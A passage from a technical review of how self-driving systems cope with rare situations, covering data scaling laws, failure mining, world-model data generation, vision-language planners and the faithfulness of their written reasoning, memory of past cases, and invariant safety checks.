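Compounding error is mainly a problem for learned policies. A rule-based planner recalculates its path from the car's current position, and the Intelligent Driver Model's formula works at any gap and speed, including ones no good driver would choose. Training a policy to recover from its mistakes therefore removes a disadvantage that rule-based planners mostly don't have. The Val14 scores are consistent with this, since closed-loop training brought a learned planner almost level with PDM-Closed in familiar kinds of scene. GIGAFLOW went further, but it needed far more simulated driving.

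Recovery training can also help with some situations that are new for other reasons. *RoG-DAgger*, which trained partly on situations its own driving led to, stopped at unfamiliar blocked roads. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead on the car's route, GIGAFLOW took a different road. A policy that often gets into awkward positions has to learn which paths are open. This knowledge carries over to obstacles of other shapes, at least if the car detects them.

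Recovery training does not easily extend to scenes whose meaning is new to the policy. The bounds for DAgger assume that the car will drive in the same world it trained in, so they cover every position the policy can reach in that world but nothing absent from it. If the simulator contains no police officers, the policy can drive a billion kilometres in it without learning what an officer's raised hand means.

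A reward can even encourage the wrong response to such a scene. At a rolling road block, a car trained with CaRL's reward would earn points for every metre it gained by passing the weaving patrol car, and would lose points only if it hit something or broke another coded limit. More practice would probably make it better at passing. To teach it to stay behind, a developer would need examples of drivers doing so, or a penalty written by someone who already knew about road blocks.

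## Finding rare failures and multiplying examples of them

To teach a car to stay behind a rolling road block, a developer has to discover that the car doesn't do so, then find or create enough examples of the right behaviour. Recording more ordinary driving would supply these examples, but very slowly.

### Why more data alone is slow

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, is the best-known recent version of this argument. A model's loss (its error as measured in training) tends to fall as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is small. With α = 0.1, cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes (10⁴)^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute the low exponent to the combination of the long tail of rare situations and recordings that show only one action when the driver often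 had several good options.

Their companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), derives the exponent as follows:

1. A rare scene with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps. Each time, it pushes the network's weights in the same useful direction, so the signal grows as pT.
2. A common scene has more than one right answer, so the recorded choices push the weights one way and then another. These pushes average out to zero, but they accumulate like a random walk, to a size of about √(T/d) in any one direction, where d is the number of input dimensions.
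3. The network learns the rare scene only when the signal is at least as large as this noise, which requires T ≈ 1/(d·p²). A scene half as common therefore needs four times as much data.
4. Suppose the i-th most common rare scene has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1. All the scenes from the i-th onwards then have a combined probability ε of about i^(1−β). If the network has learned only the scenes before the i-th, its error is roughly ε.

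Combining the last two steps gives

ε ≈ T^(−(β−1)/2β)

up to a constant factor. With β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1.

The proof covers a simple artificial problem. One common scene makes up 90% of the examples, and a coin toss decides its label. The other 10% are rare scenes whose labels are certain. The network has one hidden layer and learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would learn even more slowly. They also don't measure β for driving. With β = 2, the exponent would be 0.25, and the same improvement would take 10¹⁶ times the data.

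Since the rare labels are certain, a program that simply memorised rare scenes would need to see each one only once. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives an exponent of (β−1)/β for that case, in the notation used here. With β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so the improvement would take 10²⁰ times the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the same exponent. It also shows that if K situations were all equally common, the share still unlearned after D examples would fall much faster, as e^(−D/K).

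The long tail alone therefore gives an exponent of 0.2, and noise from ambiguous scenes halves it. The effect of the noise may depend on the training method. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) cites evidence that Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, overcomes difficulties that long-tailed data causes in language models. The Mobileye post describes its result as an information-theoretic limit, but the proof covers only one training method.

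Both posts also cite the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models as evidence that real exponents are below 0.1. The formula in the original Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of data and β is a fitted exponent unrelated to the β above. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted exponents as 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, well above 0.1. The formula also has a constant E, a floor that no amount of data can lower.

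### Scaling laws measured on driving data

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained the same model on datasets of 10,000 to 4 million recorded demonstrations, the largest containing about 30,000 hours of driving. In open-loop tests, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188. Halving that distance therefore takes about 40 times the data. In closed-loop tests, safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

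Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained driving networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. Error fell as a power of the training hours, with an exponent of about 0.4, approaching a floor rather than zero. By their formula, the floor makes up about 93% of the remaining error at 8,192 hours, so a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000. Part of the limit came from the network's size, since a larger network reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours. In closed-loop tests on two simulated highways, however, the distance driven between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre.

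In the largest study, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The loss again fell as a power law with a floor, but this time it was measured against computing power, so the exponent can't be compared directly with Mobileye's. Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor is more likely to come from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified perception inputs than from real uncertainty about what drivers will do. Ten miles of recordings of other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by the safety drivers.

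Baniodeh and colleagues also tested the models in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The models failed less often as training compute grew, which is more encouraging than the other two studies' results. But they acknowledge that the range of compute was too small to establish a law for driving performance. The failure count also combines many kinds of scene, so it doesn't show how quickly performance improves in the rarest ones.

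The table shows how much more data it would take to reduce error 10,000-fold if each formula held that far. If a formula has an error floor, the figure covers only the part of the error above it.

| Source | Exponent for data | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, β = 1.25 | 0.1 | 10⁴⁰ times |
| Zheng and colleagues, driving | 0.19 | 10²¹ times |
| *Learning Curve Theory*, β = 1.25 | 0.2 | 10²⁰ times |
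| *Agentic Large Language Models*, on Chinchilla | 0.28, with a floor | 10¹⁴ times |
| Naumann and colleagues, driving | 0.4, with a floor | 10¹⁰ times |

These formulas are not reliable over so many orders of magnitude, and distance from a human driver's path is not a crash rate. Mobileye's figure of 10⁴⁰ is probably much too high, but its practical conclusion still holds because no company can collect even ten billion times as much driving data.

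### Choosing the examples

Adding a small number of well-chosen examples can substantially reduce a model's error in situations it handles badly. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two of their 23 scenario types on which the model did badly, while keeping the whole training set at about 2 million demonstrations. For one type, going from a side road onto a main road, they raised the number of examples from 643 to 2,569, and the open-loop error fell by 22.8%. According to their power law, reducing the average error by the same percentage would require a dataset about four times as large, or 6 million more demonstrations. For the other type, raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 32.9%.

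Ordinary training doesn't prioritise rare failures, because it minimises the average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. Suppose this happens in one scene in 10,000 and the model's loss there is 0.9, against 0.01 in ordinary driving. Eliminating the loss in those rare scenes would lower the average by 0.00009. Reducing the loss in ordinary driving by just 1% would lower the average slightly more, by 0.0001.

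An older technique, *boosting*, repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz see two problems with using it for driving. If someone has mislabelled a picture, boosting gives the mistake more and more weight, and the training data may contain too few versions of a rare scene to learn from. Their alternative, *Scenario Boosting*, looks for the worst kind of scene instead of the worst single example:

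min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here s is a scenario that a person or program can describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of variations on it, each with a scene x and a correct answer y. The model f has weights θ and loss ℓ. A program searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A wrong label on one of a hundred variations affects the average only about a hundredth as much as it would affect a search for the worst single example.

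This objective ignores how often a scenario happens. A developer who followed it literally might spend months on aeroplanes in the road (one of Mobileye's examples) while the car still braked badly in rain. The objective also protects ordinary driving only if the list of scenarios includes it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, stated the aim more safely as low error on both typical and rare cases.

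### One missed pedestrian

Mobileye uses Meteor, a program built around a vision-language model, to search an index of millions of hours of driving. Each clip in the index has a description of about 120 words and scores for properties such as visibility and rarity.

Suppose the current model fails to detect a pedestrian whose legs are behind the bonnet of a parked car. Meteor first proposes a cause, which in Mobileye's example is that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together and gives too little weight to the visible part of a body when the rest is hidden. Meteor then turns this hypothesis into searches of the index, such as "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person". It ranks the results, selects the most informative ones and runs the current model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than the model's average, Meteor accepts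 the hypothesis and adds scenes of this kind to the training data. Otherwise, the original miss may have been a one-off.

If real examples are still scarce, a second tool called Genario can generate artificial versions of the scene with different lighting, weather and obstacle positions, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026).

The reproducibility test shows that the model does badly on these scenes, but the cause may not be the one proposed. People who are partly hidden are often also far away or in shadow, and that alone might make them hard to detect. A better test would compare two versions of the same picture, one with the legs visible and one with them hidden. Genario might be able to produce such pairs, though Mobileye doesn't describe using it that way.

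*Bug2Scenario* (2026) similarly distinguishes a symptom, such as a collision, from the mechanism that caused it. It started with 1,000 simulated drives from an automatic search tool, 169 of which produced a failure. Of those failures, 150 involved running a red light and only 23 involved a collision. Multiplying the failures as found would mostly produce more red-light violations, so the study oversampled the rarer ones before a language model generated variations.

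Mobileye's example is about detection, so a system with learned perception and a rule-based planner would benefit from the repair just as much. A learned policy has an advantage when the car detects everything but chooses the wrong action, because a developer can collect examples of the right action without working out a rule that covers them all, as Zheng and colleagues did for their two scenario types. For this kind of failure, *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) uses a language model to identify weaknesses in a policy's driving logs, such as late braking near intersections, and retrieve matching scenarios.

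### Learning from the fleet's own mistakes

Waymo's retraining on its fleet's mistakes depends on a model called the Critic. If a car moves off while a school bus still has its stop arm out, the Critic has to flag this as poor driving before Waymo can train on a better alternative, such as waiting until the arm folds in. The Critic then checks in simulation whether the problem is gone.

The Critic that checks the fleet's logs is a small model trained to reproduce the judgements of a larger one, which makes it practical to check far more driving than people could. Waymo says its driverless miles now far exceed its manually driven ones, so there is a lot of driving to check.

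Waymo builds its Critic, its simulator and its driving model from the same foundation model, so a gap in that model can affect all three. If it has not learned what a police car weaving across all the lanes means, the car may try to pass, the Critic may not flag the mistake, and the simulator may never produce the situation. Waymo does not say how often the Critic misses failures a person would notice. Complaints from passengers, police and regulators are still important because they don't depend on the foundation model.

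### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will look and change, and developers can use one to create artificial driving scenes. Waymo adapted the Waymo World Model from Genie 3, a general world model by Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so the adapted model can show things Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users, or describe the scene in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

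One General Motors method turns a recording of a clear day into a rainy or foggy night without changing the positions of objects. Another, GM World, can add a car cutting in, and according to Snyder it can generate snowy scenes without having trained on pictures of snow. A third, SHIFT3D, gradually changes the shape and position of an object, such as a saloon car, until the perception system has trouble detecting it. Engineers then retrain the system on the altered objects.

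To train a car to deal with an elephant, a developer needs a simulated elephant that moves like a real one as well as looking like one, and somebody has to decide what the car should do. A world model can generate a plausible guess at how the animal moves, but there are no recordings from Waymo's cars to check that guess against. The problem is probably worse for police officers and construction workers, whose movements follow conventions that differ between places.

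Independent tests of generated data give mixed results. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that earlier studies had trained on artificial pictures first and real ones afterwards, which doubled the total training. When they gave a model the same amount of training on real pictures alone, it scored 38.4 out of 100 for detecting objects. Models that also used artificial pictures from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1. The team's own method inserted new objects into existing videos. Adding 420 of the resulting examples to 28,130 real ones raised the score to 38.7, or from 34.5 to 36.1 with half as much training.

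Those tests measured only detection. For driving itself, *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that artificial data helped correct a bias in the training recordings, about a third of which showed the car only speeding up or slowing down. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the safety of training entirely on artificial data as an open problem.

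### Whether a repair carries over

A developer would need to set aside some variations before retraining to show that a repair works on the whole class of failures. For the hidden pedestrian, these might include people behind hedges or carrying large boxes, if the training examples all showed people hidden by parked cars. The developer would then run closed-loop tests to compare the old and new models on those variations and on every other important kind of scene. Without the tests on other scenes, a model that brakes for every vaguely human shape could look like an improvement.

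The companies' accounts contain no such comparison. Mobileye's posts on Meteor and Genario give no results from before and after retraining. Waymo's accounts explain how its fleet-data loop and world model work, but give no success rate for repairs or measure of side effects. Snyder reports that repeated retraining with SHIFT3D reduced near-miss collisions by more than 30%, but doesn't say how many tests there were, whether they used new objects or whether anything else got worse.

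Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence. The examples they added clearly reduced errors in the two weak scenario types, but they measured this in open-loop tests and did not report results for the other 21 types. They kept the total amount of data constant, so they must have removed other examples.

In a separate experiment, they left two scenario types out of training: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model's errors were larger in these scenes than in similar familiar ones. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the model did better at the highway obstacles than in the familiar scenes used for comparison. It had apparently combined fast driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which were in its training data. This is the recombination that the argument's first premise predicts, and it is more encouraging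 than the results on Fail2Drive. However, it comes from an open-loop test, where a plan can score well without getting the car past the obstacle.

### Failures that nobody can name

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that their program can name. One objection is that a failure nobody can name or generate will never be found. Mobileye accepts part of this objection, since Meteor is designed to ignore "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they will practically never recur. Ignoring a single freak event is sensible, but a large fleet may meet many different ones.

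Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reply that the long tail is huge but can be listed with the right tools. Under their own formula, if β = 1.25, listing the 10,000 most common kinds of rare scene would still leave about 9% of rare encounters uncovered, and reducing that to 1% would take a list of about 57 million kinds. A shorter list could be enough if one description covers many kinds, as "partly hidden pedestrian" does, but this again depends on whether repairs carry over within a class.

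A developer can also find some failures without specifying them first. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two methods that search simulated traffic for events that make a commercial planner crash. A statistical analysis then extracts the main patterns the crashes share, and these patterns caused collisions again in identical and similar scenes. The searches tended to keep finding the same few failures, and the study recommends a wider range of scenarios to prevent overfitting. SHIFT3D finds a difficult shape without a verbal description of it. General Motors trains models to flag scenes they are uncertain about for engineers to examine, though this won't help when a model is wrong but has high confidence.

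The objection is therefore overstated for failures that a computer can measure, such as a collision or a missed object. It is much more convincing for scenes whose meaning is new. If a car passes the police at a rolling road block without hitting anything or leaving the road, a search for crashes would count the drive as a success. The search could expose the mistake by comparing the car's plan with recordings of people staying behind the patrol car, if the developer has any. Otherwise, someone who knows what a road block is has to notice and report the failure.

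## Using general knowledge and remembered cases while driving

A developer's recordings may not include rolling road blocks, but people such as Hogan have written about them. A car could use this knowledge if its software includes a model trained on text and pictures from far beyond driving. When deciding what to do, the car could also look up a stored record of an earlier case and the lesson attached to it.

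### What text and pictures might add

A vision-language model first trains on a huge collection of images and text, most of it unrelated to driving, and learns to associate how things look with what people write about them. It represents a photograph of a car with flames under its bonnet much as it represents other fires, and writing about fires often mentions smoke, explosions and people standing back. Developers then train the model on driving data, so that it learns to connect such representations with paths for the car to follow. If the connection extends to fires, the car may turn around at the first burning vehicle it meets, even though no driver in the driving data did so.

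*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's question of why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and then handle unfamiliar situations. The paper gives the example of a lorry about to lose its load. A person would keep back through common sense, while a policy trained only on recordings would need many similar scenes to learn to do so. The paper proposes using a language model to supply the general knowledge that the teenager already has.

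Text and still pictures contain less information about how things move than video does. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, joins a vision-language model to a pretrained video generator, which learns about cause and effect by predicting future frames. Developers can switch the generator off in the car to save computing power.

### Adding a slow model to a fast one

Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement to drive on their own, so its foundation model combines one with a faster component. The faster component uses camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their positions. The slower one is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. Both send their output to a third component, which predicts how other road users will move and plans the car's path.

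The slow part, for example, would produce the signal to avoid a burning vehicle. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo gives no figures for how often the slow part changes the car's path or how often the change is right.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip-maker Nvidia, describes a model that writes a short explanation before it plans. Each decision has four steps:

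1. An encoder converts the pictures from two front cameras into tokens, the units that the model processes. This takes about 3 milliseconds.
2. The vision-language model processes these tokens together with the car's recent movement, which takes 17 milliseconds.
3. It writes about 40 tokens of reasoning, for instance that the car should move to the right to avoid construction barriers. This takes 70 milliseconds.
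4. A separate decoder produces a path for the next six seconds in 9 milliseconds. It works with accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path within what the car can physically do.

Producing a new plan takes 99 milliseconds in total with the written reasoning and 29 without it, so a car moving at 10 metres per second travels about 70 centimetres further before it has the plan. If the model also wrote the path token by token, the total would be 312 milliseconds. Nvidia measured these times on a powerful workstation graphics card.

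### Judging distance and movement

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, measured the spatial weakness that Waymo describes. Their dataset, from the University of California, Los Angeles and the driverless-car company Motional, contains 20,000 real driving clips of 20 seconds each, about 1% of the 10,000 hours of human driving that Motional searched. Each clip had to show something unusual that changed how the car drove, for instance by making it brake or change lanes. A strange object beside the road was not enough. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, says Motional released the dataset because nobody can devise a protocol for every edge case.

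The labels describe where objects are, what the driver decided and why, and whether other choices would have been safe. A language model drafted the explanations and people checked them. The model had access to what the driver did next, so the explanations may contain hindsight, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model not trained on this dataset, correctly answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions about geometry. When it had to give positions as coordinates, only 2.4% of its answers were close enough to count as correct. None of its predictions of how objects would move over five seconds had an average error under a metre. After training on the dataset, the open model Qwen3.5-9B reached 93% on the multiple-choice questions and 52% on coordinates, but only 0.2% on movement. A model like this can correctly describe a cyclist ahead on the right and still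 misjudge whether the car has time to pass.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, was not trained on these clips and scored 50 out of 100 for planning. UniAD, a much older design that doesn't reason in writing, scored 56 after training on them. The cameras and their positions may explain part of the difference, but Alpamayo's general knowledge did not make up for the missing examples.

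### Better explanations and better paths

Words can improve driving through training alone. If a model has to learn why the recorded driver slowed down as well as the path the driver took, its internal description of the scene may become more useful, even if it never writes a word in the car. Huang and colleagues tested this by training the same planner on the same clips with and without the reasoning labels. Their planning score is

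score = NC · DA · (0.3·EP + 0.2·C + 0.5·HL)

where NC measures the avoidance of collisions that are the car's fault, DA staying within the drivable area, EP progress, C comfort and HL similarity to the human driver's path. They then trained a version that wrote out its decision and reasons before planning.

*Alpamayo-R1* compares a planner that writes reasoning with one that outputs only a path, both trained on the same clips. The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each.

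| What changed | Source | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning labels in training, no text while driving | Huang and colleagues | Open loop, score | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning written while driving, after training on decision labels | Huang and colleagues | Open loop, score | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Reasoning in training and while driving | *Alpamayo-R1* | Open loop, path error in hard scenes | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
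| Reasoning in training and while driving | *Alpamayo-R1* | Closed loop, scenes in which the car left the road | 17% | 11% |
| Reasoning in training and while driving | *Alpamayo-R1* | Closed loop, scenes with a close encounter | 4% | 3% |

The reasoning labels clearly helped the planner in open-loop tests. The largest gain was in similarity to the human driver, which has the most weight in the score, while the collision component rose only from 94.9 to 96.3. Writing the reasoning out while driving did not clearly help, and it increased the delay from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 17 metres during that delay instead of 2.

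The path error for *Alpamayo-R1* counts only the best of six paths, so it can be low even if the car would have followed a different path. A simpler version that wrote only a brief action label before the path achieved about half of the improvement in hard scenes.

The closed-loop gain is real evidence, but it comes from few events. The difference in how often the car left the road amounts to about four or five scenes, and the difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error. If only the close encounters that were the car's fault count, the average distance between events barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, and the results exclude events after the car had moved more than 4 metres from its recorded path. Nvidia also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but doesn't give the distance.

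Another Nvidia experiment tested more directly whether better explanations improve driving. The engineers used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, which another model graded from 0 to 5. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the path error also rose, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres, and the share of paths that matched the text fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85% and cut the error to 1.92 metres. Close encounters stayed at about 6% until the engineers added a penalty for unsafe paths, which cut them to 3.7%, so most of the safety improvement came from the penalty rather than from better explanations.

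An explanation can also be wrong about what is on the road. For example, SimLingo's text named nonexistent cars or cyclists while pedestrians were walking in the lane. A reader would have learned that the plan was to slow down, but not what was in front of the car.

### Whether the path matches the stated reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a model's path matches its written reasoning. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-western Germany, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour.

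The test looks at four actions in each scene: steering and acceleration during the first three seconds of the plan, and both again during the last two. A small language model converts the text about each action into a list of numbers, z, and software picks the action whose reference list μ points in the most similar direction:

ŷ = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

Separate rules classify the planned path into the same actions. Suppose the text describes the car slowing down and steering slightly left around a closed part of the lane, then continuing straight at a steady speed. If the planned path instead goes straight at a steady speed throughout, two of the four actions match. Wagner and colleagues call a plan fully coherent only if all four match.

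They score the path itself from 0 to 10 by comparing it with reference paths. A path like the expert's gets up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction up to 4, and a crash 0. A path that resembles none of the references gets at most 3.5. The table also gives the score when software uses a simple model of how a car moves to carry out the actions in the text, and the score after removing the reasoning.

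| Model | Fully coherent plans | Score of own path | Score when following the text | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.7 | 4.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.1 | 4.1 | – |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.2 | 3.5 | – |

Full coherence is a strict measure. If each action matched independently 80% of the time, only 41% of plans would be fully coherent. But Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths, matched only 56% of individual actions. The classifier is unlikely to have caused this low rate by misreading the text, because it correctly recognised about 95% of reworded actions in a separate test.

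For eight of the ten models tested, following the text gave a better path than the model's own. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models choose sound actions in words but fail to turn them into paths. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may come from their tuning the simple car model on other scenes from the same dataset, which the language models had not trained on. For both Alpamayo models, the two strongest planners, following the text made the path worse.

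Removing the reasoning hardly changed the paths of the four models built for driving. Wagner and colleagues also made the Alpamayo models generate nonsense instead of reasoning, and the paths were still mostly sensible. The planner probably gets most of its information directly from the camera images. In OneVL, a separate component produces the text, so the text has no influence on the path.

These results weaken another of the study's claims, that reasoning models generalise better to unusual scenes. Of the four driving models with reasoning, all but AutoVLA scored higher than the three without it, which scored between 2.7 and 3.5. However, the models also differ in size and training data. The advantage also remained when the reasoning was absent, so the reasoning text generated while driving cannot have caused it. Reasoning labels in training may still have contributed, as they did in nuReasoning.

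All of this evidence is open-loop, and the path score correlates only moderately (0.59) with closed-loop scores in a simulator. In some systems, a language model chooses what to do and separate software carries it out. A good choice helps only if the software has a well-designed manoeuvre for it, and closed-loop results are mixed. ROSE-Drive's prepared skills helped BridgeDrive considerably on new Fail2Drive routes, but the interPlan planner that used a language model to choose manoeuvres did much worse than PDM-Closed.

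### DiLu's memory of past cases

DiLu is an early design for a car that looks up earlier cases. A language model drives in a simple motorway simulator and makes one decision per second:

1. Software describes the scene in words, including the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles, then converts the description into a list of numbers.
2. It finds the stored scenes with the most similar numbers and gives the language model up to five of them, each with the reasoning and decision that suited it.
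3. The language model, GPT-3.5, writes its reasoning and chooses to accelerate, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes to the left or right.
4. If the drive ends without a crash, the software adds a few of its important decisions to the memory.
5. After a crash, a stronger model, GPT-4, receives the scene and the faulty reasoning. It has to identify the mistake, give the right decision and suggest how to avoid similar errors. The software stores the corrected reasoning with the description of that scene.

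Suppose the car keeps its speed because the next lane is full, then hits a slower car ahead. The corrected entry might explain that the gap was too short for the difference in speed and that the car should have braked. When a later scene has a similar description, the language model receives this entry before it decides. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, and a person can read or delete the entry. But nobody tests the entry in a drive before adding it to the memory, so a bad one could also influence later decisions.

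Without any memory, the car never completed the 30-second task and usually crashed within five seconds. With 40 stored cases, the median run lasted more than 25 seconds. This comparison exaggerates what the individual lessons contribute, because the examples also show the language model how to do the task at all. A more useful test started with 20 cases:

| Memory | Median seconds without a crash | Shortest run |
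|---|---|---|
| 20 initial cases | 10 | 2 |
| With 12 successes added | 24.5 | 3 |
| With 6 corrected mistakes added | 21.5 | 4 |
| With both added | 24.5 | 5 |

Six corrected mistakes helped almost as much as twelve successes, but adding them to the successes did not raise the median any further.

Wen and colleagues also compared DiLu with GRAD, a reinforcement-learning policy. Both succeeded about 70% of the time on a four-lane road, DiLu with 40 remembered cases and GRAD after 600,000 training drives. On a busier five-lane road, DiLu's success rate fell by about half, to 35%, while GRAD's performance fell by 85%. DiLu's memory transferred better, but each setting had only ten test scenes, and the new road had the same kinds of vehicle and required the same five actions.

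DiLu received exact positions from the simulator and took 5 to 10 seconds per decision. A real car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 50 to 100 metres in that time.

### Retrieving failures by the shape of the road

In *DriveVLA-M0*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a much faster memory that contains only failures. They run a trained planner on recorded or artificial scenes and store the scenes where its path scores badly, together with the expert's path. In the car, a separate network summarises the road layout and surrounding traffic in the camera image, and the software searches for stored failures with similar summaries. If none is close enough, the planner works as usual. Otherwise, the software briefly trains a small set of extra weights on the retrieved cases before planning, then resets those weights for the next scene.

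They tested this on NAVSIM, which simulates a planned path for a few seconds without letting the traffic react. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort.

| Use of past failures | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 91.0 |
| Further training before the test, no retrieval | 91.2 |
| Retrieval by the vision-language model's description | 90.7 |
| Retrieval by road layout | 91.7 |
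| Retrieval by road layout and traffic | 92.3 |

Retrieving failures worked better than ordinary further training on them. Adding artificial scenes to bring the memory to 10,000 cases raised the score to 94.1 without retraining the planner. Looking up cases takes 15 milliseconds and the brief training step takes another 26, so delay is a much smaller problem than in DiLu.

When Xing and colleagues required nearly identical scenes before using the memory, the score fell to 89.4. This is hard to explain, because the planner should then have worked as usual almost every time and scored about 91.0. Until someone explains it, the gain of 1.3 points is only modest evidence that the memory helps. On a harder set with follow-up scenes, the system scored 47.0, compared with 45.3 for the best earlier system listed, but Xing and colleagues report no score there for a version without memory.

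Which lessons the car can reuse depends on how it judges similarity between scenes. Two scenes may both fit the description "construction zone" although the free lane is on the left in one and on the right in the other. This probably explains why retrieval by the vision-language model's description did slightly worse than no memory. A search by road layout could instead retrieve a lesson about overtaking when a police car weaves across the lanes in a rolling road block, because the layout may be almost the same as when an ordinary slow car changes lanes. In that case, the flashing lights and what they mean should count for more than the positions of the vehicles.

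*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) adds a written memory of the current drive to a version of Alpamayo 2 and tests it at all-way stops, where a car has to remember who arrived first. The memory contains no lessons from earlier drives. A similar memory might also have helped the Waymo car that moved off after losing sight of a police officer.

Software can retrieve traffic rules the same way it retrieves remembered cases. This could help when a car enters a new state or country, because a developer could replace the stored rules without collecting new recordings. But a rule that an officer's signals override a traffic light helps only if the software's description of the scene includes the officer. The planner must also follow the retrieved rule, and the KITScenes results show that a planner's path may not match even the text it generates itself.

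## Checks that must hold in every situation

An invariant check tests each planned path or command against a condition meant to hold in any scene, and can block it before the car carries it out. Unlike a rule retrieved from memory, this separate check doesn't rely on the planner to apply it. The name comes from mathematics, where a set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it.

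*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses an older distinction from computer science between *safety*, meaning that bad things do not happen, and *liveness*, meaning that good things eventually do. Invariant checks concern only safety. A car that never moves passes nearly all of them, so a fair test has to measure how much a check reduces progress as well as how many collisions it prevents.

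An invariant check must hold in every situation, whereas traffic rules have exceptions and some change at national borders. A police officer can wave drivers through a red light, for example, but cannot change the distance a car needs to stop, which depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface. An invariant check applies while the car is driving, and faster progress does not excuse a failure. A training reward, by contrast, influences the policy only during training, when the policy can learn to accept a small risk of collision in return for faster progress. Even a policy trained with a heavy penalty for collisions may plan one in a new scene.

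### A following distance with a proof

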